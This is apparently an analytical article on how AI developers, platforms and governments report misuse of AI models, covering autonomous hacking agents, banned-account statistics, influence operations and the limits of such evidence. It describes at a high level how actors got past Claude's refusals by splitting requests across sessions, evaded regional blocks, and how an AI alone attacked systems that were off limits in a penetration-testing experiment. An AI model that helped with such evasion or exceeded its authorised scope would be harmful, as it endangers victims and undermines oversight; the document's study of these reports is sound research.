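SiliconANGLE wrote that, according to the September tracker, Google had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. CyberInsider reported a narrower claim, that Google had not seen an automated system find a zero-day and then exploit it against a real target. A China-linked espionage group had tried to design an autonomous hacking framework with Gemini but never got past trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

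Google's position then changed quickly. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised on handling "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who used ARTEX and similar frameworks, which run agents to test a network's defences. On 16 November, Google said in the title of its next tracker that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent.

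In *Google: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived"*, Mancini (2026) quotes Google as saying that such systems continuously read software updates, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack on it, "all without human involvement". The attack then works against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Building it is easier than discovering a zero-day, because the update shows roughly where the flaw is. If CyberInsider described the September limit correctly, Google may still not have seen what it said was missing, but if SiliconANGLE did, the November attacks were something Google had not seen before.

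An attack described as "fully automated" may still involve a person. According to Mancini, Google put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both descriptions fit if a person sets the system's aim and starts it, and the system does the rest. Otto added that the tools were faster but less stealthy, and left noisy traces even when they succeeded. Defenders therefore have a fair chance of noticing such an attack, but perhaps not in time to stop it.

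### The 832 banned accounts

The trackers mostly cover striking cases. Guru and colleagues' June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts gives a better idea of how more ordinary hackers used a model between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators identified the accounts. Guru and colleagues matched the activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and found 482 techniques across all 14 of its tactics.

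| What actors used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. The median actor used 16 techniques, a number that Guru and colleagues thought might have indicated a well-resourced and mature operation five years earlier. Four-fifths of the actors misused Claude Code, the programming agent.

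The share of actors with a risk score of medium or higher also rose over the year, from about 33 per cent in the first six months to about 56 per cent in the second. Requests related to developing tools fell by 12 per cent and those related to phishing by 8.6 per cent. Requests for help with listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9 per cent, and those for automating data theft by 6.2 per cent. Attackers usually need these last two only after they have gained access to a system. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the increase in risk. Samples like this one generally have this problem, because the actors a company catches can change over time.

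### What separated high-risk from low-risk actors

The clearest marker of a high-risk actor was *lateral movement*, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 actors who used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The highest-risk actors were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use Claude to extract stored passwords or install web shells, which are small scripts that let an attacker control a server remotely. Phishing and disguising malware were about equally common among high-risk and low-risk actors.

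Technical skill correlated only weakly with the other parts of the risk score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did the number of techniques an actor used (0.27). It also made no significant difference whether an actor used the chat window, the programming agent or a direct software connection.

The scoring method partly explains the result about lateral movement. Guru and colleagues gave lateral movement, password extraction and web shells the heaviest risk weights, so actors who used them would tend to score higher anyway. They avoided a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score before calculating the correlation. The weights seem reasonable, since someone moving through a victim's network is already doing harm, while someone writing malware may never use it.

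GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese campaign of 2025, had the study's highest score, 100, but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. It stood out because its framework let agents carry out one step after another and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no code for this, so anyone who relied on the codes alone would have missed the development that Guru and colleagues considered most important. Anthropic has since discussed with MITRE how the catalogue could cover it.

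### Seven areas of harm

The September 2026 report was broader than the study of banned accounts, but it covered only cases that Anthropic considered notable or novel. The table gives one finding from each of the report's seven areas.

| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hacking | None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, but AI greatly reduced the labour they needed |
| Influence operations | Most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement |
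| Surveillance | One office of a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams |
| Scams and fraud | A dating-app network had about three AI personas for every real person, and paid the real people to make video calls |
| Biological misuse | Scientists evaded regional blocks to get help with research that could serve medicine or weapons |
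| Conventional weapons | Weapons developers used Claude to write software for hardware they already had |
| Distillation | Seven Chinese AI developers were behind further covert campaigns to copy Claude's abilities |

In several areas, people used Claude in place of staff they would otherwise have needed to hire. One operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and, playing the role of an expert, checked whether the deception was convincing. Anthropic thought the operator's employer was probably a contractor for Chinese state security, but had low confidence in this.

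The surveillance cases also revealed a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards, which were better at recognising openly malicious requests than dangerous software. Claude refused when two Iranian security units explicitly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it helped with many of their requests for surveillance tools. Claude also refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian actor, but it refused less consistently when the actor split the work into small pieces across several sessions.

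Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos models, which was a distillation case. The rest of this misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5, which the company had released in June, was more capable than those models and had stronger safeguards. The report therefore provides little evidence of what an attacker could do with the most capable models if their safeguards failed.

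### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic wrote that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", so the most automated attack is not necessarily the most dangerous. Autonomy is how much the AI does without a person directing it, while the severity of the harm depends on factors such as who the victims are and what the attacker takes or damages.

In one of its cases, GTG-10007 ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule with no person involved, and they collected material including public documents and social media profiles. In another, the Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 did more harm by any ordinary standard, although a person made each decision about whom to target. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

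One actor may also give different parts of a campaign different levels of autonomy. GTG-20006 used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens and copy files from victims' cloud storage, but people chose the victims. Calling a whole campaign "autonomous" or "human-directed" can hide these differences.

Anthropic argues that autonomy still matters because an agent reduces the cost of an attack but leaves the likely profit about the same, so targets that once weren't worth a criminal's time become attractive. If this is right, automation should mainly increase the number of victims, especially among small organisations that used to escape attention because robbing them paid too little. The cases are consistent with this argument but don't show whether it is right, because Anthropic didn't compare the victims with those of earlier years.

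### How few people influence operations reach

Anthropic's most consistent finding about influence operations was that they rarely reached a real audience. It scored eight of the nine operations in its September report on the Breakout Scale, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one, the radio operation in the Central African Republic, in Category Four. The campaigns OpenAI has reported have mostly scored low too, with "Dark Clark" as the main exception.

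State media had the widest genuine reach because its outlets already had listeners and viewers before anyone there used Claude. In GTG-24015, the case Anthropic left unscored, people working for Russian outlets used Claude as a sub-editor, which made the articles cheaper to produce. At least one piece of text went out on Russian television or radio, and a Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had roughly 2,000 views.

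Anthropic lacked evidence of how many people some of the other operations reached. In one case, an operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates ghost-wrote speeches for a session of the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the speeches reached their intended audience. Low scores in such cases partly reflect the limits of what investigators could find.

A campaign that reaches few people can also do serious harm. The campaign linked to the MEK had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, imitate him, and hold political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The operators compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people there and sorted targets by details such as their city and arrest history. Anthropic put this campaign in Category Two on the Breakout Scale. That rating fairly describes how far the content spread, but the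 scale doesn't measure the danger to Iranians who confided in the impersonator.

### Biological misuse

Anthropic published five cases of possible misuse of Claude for biological weapons, and knew of no other private company that had published such evidence about its own platform. The cases involved working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, who got access through resellers or by disguising their location. They were researching dangerous viruses and toxins, and used Claude for tasks ranging from editing documents to planning studies and analysing data. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm. It concluded that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat, but that research programmes connected to states of concern were routinely evading its controls.

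The company banned the accounts and used the cases to improve its safeguards. It also informed governments and other AI developers about the covert access platform. It concluded that only vetted users should get the most advanced biological capabilities.

### Why OpenAI's picture differs from Anthropic's and Google's

In October 2026, OpenAI wrote that the two operations it had just disrupted, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", resembled operations from before the AI age. Both used invented people to win the trust of real researchers or editors. Five weeks later, Google announced that the era of autonomous attacks had begun. The two accounts differ in large part because OpenAI was writing about propaganda and Google about hacking.

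AI agents are better suited to hacking than to propaganda. An agent that tries a stolen password gets an immediate result and can try something else if it fails. It can repeat this thousands of times without help. A propagandist's agent can post a thousand comments, but it gets no quick or reliable sign that anyone has changed their mind. Writing was probably never the main obstacle for propagandists either. They need people to notice and believe them, and making text easier to produce does little to help when social media is already full of it.

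Anthropic's September report allows a rough test of whether the type of activity explains most of the contrast between the companies, because Anthropic investigated both hacking and influence operations over the same months. The report found that agents ran much of the work in the hacking cases and that the influence operations mostly failed to find an audience, as one would expect if that explanation were right.

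It doesn't explain everything, because some of the influence operations Anthropic reported were themselves heavily automated. The Bangladeshi operator's software produced false stories in fixed batches and queued the videos months in advance. The MEK campaign kept its instructions in an AI agent's permanent memory, so the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The operators OpenAI reported seem to have used ChatGPT more traditionally, for writing and editing, though OpenAI may also have seen less of their work.

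The comparison is even harder because OpenAI's posts from June to October 2026 covered influence operations and distillation, not hacking. Its remark about old playbooks did cover hackers, but it dates from October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002. The October 2026 post is therefore not evidence that hackers on ChatGPT were still working in the old way.

The companies' accounts of hackers' methods are more alike than their headlines suggest. Mancini quoted Hultquist's view that the autonomous attacks Google found do not use "groundbreaking methods" and mostly exploit problems that organisations have failed to fix. Anthropic likewise listed stolen credentials, phishing and devices without the latest updates. Most hacking still largely follows familiar methods, but an agent can now carry out much of it. Such agents were still unusual among the 832 hackers Anthropic banned up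 to March 2026, of whom only 54 used Claude to move through a victim's network. That share may have grown since, because most of the intrusions in Google's September and November trackers came later.

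## What the published cases cannot show

Anthropic and Google described much more AI-run hacking in late 2026 than in their earlier reports. Their case studies are good evidence that such attacks happen, but the number of cases can't show how common misuse is or how fast it is growing. Misuse of a company's own models appears in its threat reports only if the company detects it and decides to publish the case. Google also covers some operations that used other companies' models, which it has to learn about in other ways.

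### How selection changes the number of cases

For misuse of a company's own models, a simple formula describes the problem:

published cases = operations using AI × share using this provider × share detected × share published

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 operations use AI in a year. If 30 per cent of them use a particular provider's models, that provider has 300 operations on its service. If it detects 20 per cent of these, it finds 60, and if it publishes 10 per cent of what it finds, readers see six cases:

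1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 6

If a provider improves its detection from 20 to 40 per cent of misuse, the number of cases it publishes would rise from six to twelve, although the amount of misuse hasn't changed. The number would also double if misuse doubled, if twice as many operators chose this provider, or if the company published twice the share of the cases it detected. The same uncertainty affects the rise in risk that Guru and colleagues found among 832 banned accounts.

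Working backwards from the six cases does not help much either. A reader might guess that the provider's share is between 10 and 50 per cent, that it detects between 5 and 50 per cent of operations, and that it publishes between 5 and 30 per cent of those. Six cases would then be consistent with anywhere from 80 to 24,000 operations.

Selection also distorts the mix of cases, because companies don't detect or publish every kind of misuse at the same rate. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 operations are frauds and 100 are espionage. At the original rates, the provider would find 54 frauds and six espionage operations. If it published the two most unusual frauds and four of the espionage cases, readers would again see six cases, but two-thirds would be espionage even though fraud was nine times as common.

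Anthropic's September 2026 report has about 40 pages on influence operations, 37 on hacking, and only four on scams and fraud. These page counts don't mean that propagandists on Claude outnumber fraudsters by ten to one, because Anthropic did not try to select typical cases.

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay looked for this kind of bias in older reports on hacking. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. They argued that firms look at only some threats and publish "a subset of the subset", favouring unusual techniques and high-profile victims, especially in richer countries. According to iGuRu's *Security reports*, only 82 of the 629 commercial reports concerned threats to civil society, and 22 of those focused on them. Most of the research centres' reports did. The centres also choose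 what to study, so neither group's reports give the true proportion of threats to civil society, but the gap between them shows how much the published record depends on who investigates.

AI developers may not have quite the same bias. A security firm tends to see attacks on its customers, while a developer sees the attackers' accounts, whether or not the victims could afford protection. For example, Anthropic's report includes many cases of surveillance of dissidents. But a developer that picks novel cases to publish will still under-report ordinary ones.

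### Counts without a denominator

In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting in 2024, according to Anvilogic's *OpenAI Tracks Phish, Malware Tooling, And Low-Reach Influence Campaigns*. That is about two a month. The count measures OpenAI's enforcement, and its significance would depend on whether investigators had examined 50 suspicious networks or 5,000.

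The number of networks is also of limited use as a measure, because networks vary so much in size. The Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts would count as one network, and so might a reseller's single account used by a dozen unrelated customers. Counts of bans can include the same person many times. OpenAI's Russian-speaking malware developer, who used a new account for every conversation, could alone add dozens of bans to the total.

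A list of countries is even less informative. A country goes on the list when investigators find one user there, so an amateur in one country counts as much as a hundred hacking teams in another. VPNs may also make a user appear to be in the wrong country.

Anthropic publishes some totals outside its threat reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists a transparency page with figures for banned accounts, appeals, reports of child sexual abuse material and requests from law enforcement. But the September 2026 threat report has no such figures, as Martin noted, and a reader can't match a general total of bans to the report's seven areas of harm.

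| Figure a company could publish | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, reviewed and banned, by type of misuse | How often suspicion proved correct, and which types were common |
| Cases investigated but not published | How selective the report is |
| What first led investigators to each case | Whether an increase followed a change in detection |
| Violations found in a random sample of conversations | How common misuse is, including misuse that the usual systems miss |

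The random sample would be the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on anyone already suspecting misuse. It would work better for common abuses than for rare ones. If one conversation in a million belonged to a hacking operation, a sample of 100,000 would most likely contain none. Reviewers would also miss requests that look innocent on their own, such as the Burke Institute's social media posts. And they would have to read the conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong.

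Companies could also compare the operations they catch to estimate the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one company found 50 operations and another found 40, with ten in common. The second company would have found a fifth of the first company's operations. If it found the same share of all operations, its 40 would imply a total of about 200. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, but the method assumes that the two searches are independent. AI companies give each other tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Operators who stick to one company's model reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

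The overlap between what different investigators find can be very small. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) describes a comparison of the indicators that two leading commercial vendors supplied for 22 threat actors. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) puts the overlap at 2.5 to 4.0 per cent. If specialist vendors see such different traces of the same groups, one AI developer's view is probably far from complete.

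### Misuse that a provider can't see

The largest gap in the published cases is probably the misuse of open-weight models, which some people modify to remove their safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) concludes that testing these uncensored models on a large scale is infeasible, and proposes studying their names, descriptions and training data instead. This approach could show how many uncensored models are available, but not how many criminals use them.

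One of OpenAI's cases shows how much of an operation can happen outside the developer's view. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. If the user had edited the status reports with a local model too, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

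Actors who use several models also make trends hard to read. If stricter safeguards push operators from Claude to a local model, Anthropic will find fewer cases while total misuse stays the same. Politology's decision to run models on its own hardware would have this effect.

Stolen access hides people who are still using the service. Anthropic found that one of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals had used a victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Resold access may not be access to the advertised model at all. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their credentials. Some customers may believe they have used Claude.

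Developers also see less of the misuse by customers with zero data retention. An automated filter may still stop a dangerous request as it arrives, but misuse that can be seen only across many conversations is likely to go undetected.

Some languages and regions probably get less attention as well. The radio operation in the Central African Republic was discovered because outside investigators obtained two invoices, and not every country has a group like All Eyes on Wagner watching it. A region may therefore have few published cases because it has few operations or because few people are looking for them.

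Finally, companies are more likely to catch careless people. The data thief frkoo exposed a server address and several access tokens for Telegram bots, which helped investigators. More disciplined criminals may work quite differently from the ones in the reports. The same problem applies to propaganda. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* reports that the international assessment found little evidence of AI manipulating people at scale, but warned that manipulative AI content is hard to detect. The low Breakout Scale scores in developers' reports cover only the operations that somebody recognised.

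### Why a log of prompts can't establish uplift

To measure uplift, investigators need to know what the same actor would have achieved without AI, and prompt logs contain almost no evidence about that.

The log of an attack may not show how much AI helped, because that depends on what the attacker could have done without it. One intruder using AI went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. AI might have saved some time for an expert who could have done this alone in a day, or made the attack possible for a beginner, and the commands in the log could be identical in both cases. Investigators can look for signs of the user's skill, but an expert may ask basic questions out of laziness, and a beginner may paste in an expert's instructions.

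Uplift also depends on whether "without AI" means without any model or only without the developer's own. In the operation against Japan's prime minister, ChatGPT gave no help with the planning, but the people involved had other models. AI as a whole could have helped them a lot while OpenAI's model added almost nothing. A government deciding whether to restrict all advanced models would care about the total uplift, while a company deciding whether to block a request needs to know how much its own model adds.

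The reports often don't show what the misuse led to, either. In a romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait", the scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Even audited accounts would not show how much ChatGPT contributed to the scam's income, because romance scams made money long before ChatGPT, and targeted advertisements seem to have brought in many of this scam's victims.

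Occasionally a case includes its own comparison. In a Russian-linked operation called "Fish Food", some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. That reasoning about reach is sound, but the comparison doesn't measure how much labour the operators saved by using AI.

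### Experiments with and without AI

The best way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people and withhold it from others. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use an AI model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The AI group used Claude Code, but ran it on a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers also had the same AI system attack the network alone.

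Experts scored each finding from one point, for minor information, to eight, for complete control of a machine or something equivalent.

| Result | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

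The tester with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the uplift was large and fairly consistent. But the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI. The AI alone found many weaknesses but never got past the outer part of the network. A threat report that counted only the weaknesses an attacker found would not show how far the attacker got.

The experiment doesn't show how much uplift criminals get from Claude or ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing, whereas a criminal using a commercial service may face refusals and bans. Criminals can also spend months on a target. Still, the result is better evidence of uplift than an investigator's guess about how many people an attack would once have needed.

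Biology is harder to study in this way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI outperformed novices without it on computer-based tasks. On many of the tests, though, the novices with AI did worse than the models alone, perhaps because they relied on the models too little. Making a weapon requires much more than doing well on such tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thorough studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development are rare because they are expensive and raise legal and ethical problems. It also says it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

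### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) came close to comparing the same actor with and without AI. It studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from other sites. On 20 September it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. This was obvious because some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions.

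The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dipped in the two months before, so the researchers used the busier period before the dip as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. The site also covered a wider range of topics, and in a survey experiment the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the old ones.

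Wack and colleagues couldn't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time. The model is also very old by now. Still, they had every article from both periods, not just the ones a company found interesting, and they didn't need access to OpenAI's records.

### What criminals say to each other

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for AI use among people on underground crime forums, whether or not a developer had caught them. They found 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, sorted them by computer and studied about 3,200 closely. One author read more than 20,000 further discussions.

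The researchers found little disruption. AI mostly helped people who could already program, while beginners still preferred ready-made scripts. The clearest effects were in businesses already highly automated, such as search-engine spam, social media bots and some romance scams. The researchers later extended the data to July 2026 and found that large numbers of forum users had started using Claude for coding from January, but mainly for general programming. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it.

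Their method also accidentally demonstrated selection bias. They built one sample by having a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted coding. Taken alone, this sample gave a "wholly misleading" picture, because other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples. A company that searches its records for autonomous hacking and writes up the best examples could mislead its readers in the same way, even if everything it writes is true.

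These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's view that autonomous attack methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Both may be right, because Anthropic was describing selected cases, and a few capable groups could run such attacks while most forum users don't. Hughes and colleagues didn't set out to study state hackers or organised crime, and successful criminals have little reason to explain their methods on a forum. The forum evidence is better than Anthropic's for judging what is ordinary in the criminal underground, but worse for judging what is possible.

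### Reviews and incident data

Combining the developers' reports doesn't remove their biases. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that threat actors use AI to work faster but rarely for novel attacks. This fairly summarizes what the companies published, but all three chose which cases to include. The paper also describes JadePuffer, a July 2026 ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely. Four months later, Google reported what Otto's headline called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Claims that an attack is the first of its kind depend heavily on definitions and on which cases have become public.

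Incident databases that rely on news coverage have a similar weakness, since a developer's report can generate that coverage. Records from firms that help victims after a break-in are more promising because they start with the harm, whichever model the attacker used. But these firms usually recover the attacker's tools and not the prompts, so they may be unable to tell whether the attacker used AI. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the international safety report says it is difficult to confirm whether AI has increased the number of real-world incidents.

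Even the incident data may not be fully separate from the developers' reports. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security breaches, includes some of Guru and colleagues' results. A reader who found the same pattern in both could mistake Anthropic's data for independent confirmation.

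## How the reports compare with those of platforms, security firms and governments

Social media platforms, security firms and governments also report on hackers and propagandists, and many began well before the AI developers did. These publishers see different parts of a campaign and have different powers to stop it. Four documents from the summer of 2026 give a fair idea of how each kind of publisher works.

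In *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues (2026) at the security firm ReliaQuest described hackers who took over hotel WiFi equipment to get into business travellers' Microsoft accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covered propaganda networks, scams, terrorist groups and spyware companies on Facebook and Instagram. The government example is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, and the AI developer's document is Anthropic's September report.

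| | AI developer | Platform | Security firm | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic | Meta | Capraro and colleagues | FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force |
| What it sees best | Users' requests and the model's answers | Accounts, posts, followers and advertising payments | Customers' networks and the attackers' servers | Secret intelligence, seized records and victims' reports |
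| What it can do | Ban accounts and change the model's safeguards | Remove accounts, posts and advertisements | Protect customers and publish ways to detect the attack | Search, seize, arrest, charge and impose sanctions |
| What it usually publishes | A description of the case, sometimes with indicators | Numbers of accounts and followers, advertising spending and indicators | Indicators, analysis of malware and levels of confidence | Indicators and advice, or allegations in court papers |
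| Who can check it | Security teams, but only the indicators | Researchers, if the accounts or websites are still visible | Anyone with network logs | Anyone with network logs, or a court if there is a trial |
| Delay in the cases discussed here | Up to nine months | One to eight months | Weeks | Months to years |

### Meta and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Meta removes propaganda networks under a rule against *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, which it defines as accounts and pages on its services "working together to mislead people using false identities". The rule covers conduct rather than content, so a network can break it even if it posts only accurate news, and it applies to domestic political parties as well as foreign states.

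Meta's case studies generally report how many accounts and pages it removed, how many people followed them, how much the operators spent on advertising, and where the operators were. A platform can add facts that an AI developer lacks. In the International Burke Institute case, which began with a tip from OpenAI, Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Facebook pages and eight Instagram accounts. The operators had made videos in which invented analysts and journalists talked to the camera. They had also spent about $6,400 on advertisements, which they paid for mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. OpenAI could not have learned about these payments from ChatGPT conversations unless a user had mentioned them.

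Meta also found links to people in Russia. Until then, the main evidence for the operators' location was OpenAI's account records. Meta started from OpenAI's tip, but it has its own login and payment data, so its finding gives the claim some separate support, although it published none of that data.

Only about 200 accounts followed the institute's Facebook pages, and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts. But advertisements can reach people who never follow the page behind them, and Meta did not publish the number of views, so readers can't tell how many people the $6,400 in advertising reached.

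Josh Goldstein, a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, wrote that Meta's reports contain "some of the strongest attributions in the field". This is plausible, because a platform can combine logins, payments and the links between accounts in a way few outsiders can. But readers have to trust Meta's judgement about who ran a network, as they do with OpenAI's. Meta does publish indicators that others can use to look for the same operators elsewhere. It shares them on GitHub, a public site for code and data.

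Meta found some use of generative AI in every influence network in its August report. One network it removed had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts and was run from Israel, apparently for paying clients. Some of the accounts used an AI company's model to write comments automatically, which made the network's main accounts look popular. The AI company, which Meta did not name, could presumably have seen the requests for comments, but not the roughly 248,000 accounts that followed the network on Instagram.

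Meta makes AI models too, and the August report includes a month of data on attempts to use its assistant, Meta AI, for hacking. Nearly 92 per cent of the prompts that its classifier flagged involved developing exploits, and only 1 per cent involved avoiding detection. Guru and colleagues, by contrast, found that 84.4 per cent of the hackers Anthropic banned had used Claude to avoid detection.

Much of this gap may come from how the companies counted. Meta counted prompts, while Guru and colleagues counted accounts, and one relevant request among thousands could put an account in the 84.4 per cent. Meta's classifier may also be better at recognising exploits than evasion. Meta warned that its results depend on where and how it looks.

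Meta thought the pattern fitted its view that AI is bringing less skilled people into hacking. The percentages are weak evidence for this because they don't show how skilled the users were or whether their number had grown.

Meta (2026) lists its reports back to September 2017. The company published monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour from 2020 to early 2022, then quarterly reports, and now publishes twice a year. Less frequent reports mean longer delays. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta removed Russian networks that were trying to influence the vote, but its report on them is dated August. The report's label, "H2 2026", is misleading because the report mostly covers Meta's actions in the first half of the year.

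### Google's bulletins

Google publishes a quarterly list of the influence operations it has removed, mostly from YouTube. The *TAG Bulletin* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, was the final issue named after Google's Threat Analysis Group. The series is now called the Influence Operations Bulletin.

An entry in Google's bulletin is usually two sentences long. For May 2026, for example, *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) records that Google closed 5,090 YouTube channels belonging to an operation linked to China. The channels had uploaded videos in Chinese and English about Chinese and American foreign affairs. The entry doesn't name the channels, give their view counts or explain the link to China. The standard format also doesn't cover whether the operators used AI, although Google reports on the misuse of Gemini elsewhere.

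Readers can do little with such entries except add them up. The Asia Business Daily's *Google Shuts Down 449 Korean Political YouTube Channels over 'Opinion Manipulation'* (2026) added up those for South Korea and found that 367 of the 449 closures came in May, shortly before local elections. The bulletin also allows a rough check on whether Google favoured one side, and it shows that Google acted against both. Of those 367 channels, 195 belonged to campaigns that criticised the South Korean government, 151 to campaigns that supported it, and 21 to a campaign that did both. But the entries don't identify who ran the channels, and without the channels' names, nobody outside Google can check whether it closed the right ones.

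The bulletins are fairly prompt and regular, however. Google reported its April to June closures on 31 July. The bulletins also include many ordinary domestic campaigns that would probably be too dull for an AI developer's report, so they may give a better idea of what the company usually finds.

### Twitter's archive

Twitter released far more data than Meta or Google. In October 2018 it published more than ten million tweets from accounts it had connected to Iran and to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. By the end of 2021 the archive had grown to more than 200 million tweets from operations in 17 countries, along with their images and videos. Anyone could download the files, although Twitter disguised the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers.

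With the tweets themselves, researchers could examine questions that Twitter had not answered, such as whether the propaganda had worked. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues combined information on the Internet Research Agency's accounts with a survey of almost 1,500 American Twitter users, whom pollsters had interviewed more than once during the 2016 campaign. They worked out which of these users could have seen the agency's tweets. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

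Other researchers used the archive to train programs to recognise new propaganda accounts and to study how operators divided their work. They could also check Twitter's decisions about which accounts belonged together.

Researchers can't do any of this with the reports of AI developers alone. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what operators asked for and sometimes list accounts, but they don't release the prompts and outputs. A researcher can try to collect the resulting posts from social media, but a platform may already have deleted them. No one outside Anthropic can check whether all the conversations grouped under a GTG number came from one actor.

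The archive, too, contained only operations that Twitter had caught. Twitter made its last public release in December 2021 and planned to give later data only to approved researchers. That programme stalled after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Of the three series, only Meta's and Google's were still running in 2026.

### Government advisories, VIGINUM and indictments

A joint technical advisory is a warning from several government agencies to people who run computer networks. It typically describes a group's methods, lists indicators and recommends defences. In the United States, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) regularly publish these advisories, often with agencies from allied countries.

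The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, for example, marked their advisory of 26 August 2026 on QTFY, a hacking group linked to China, as free for anyone to share. They also asked victims to report when and where an attack had happened, how many people it affected and what equipment it involved. Agencies can combine such reports from many victims, while an AI developer may not know who the victims are.

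Every agency that signs a government advisory has to accept the text, and officials must leave out or declassify anything that came from a secret source. Readers therefore often get a firm statement about who was responsible with little of the evidence for it. Critics made the same complaint about Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, but advisories, unlike that report, usually include indicators that network owners can look for in their logs.

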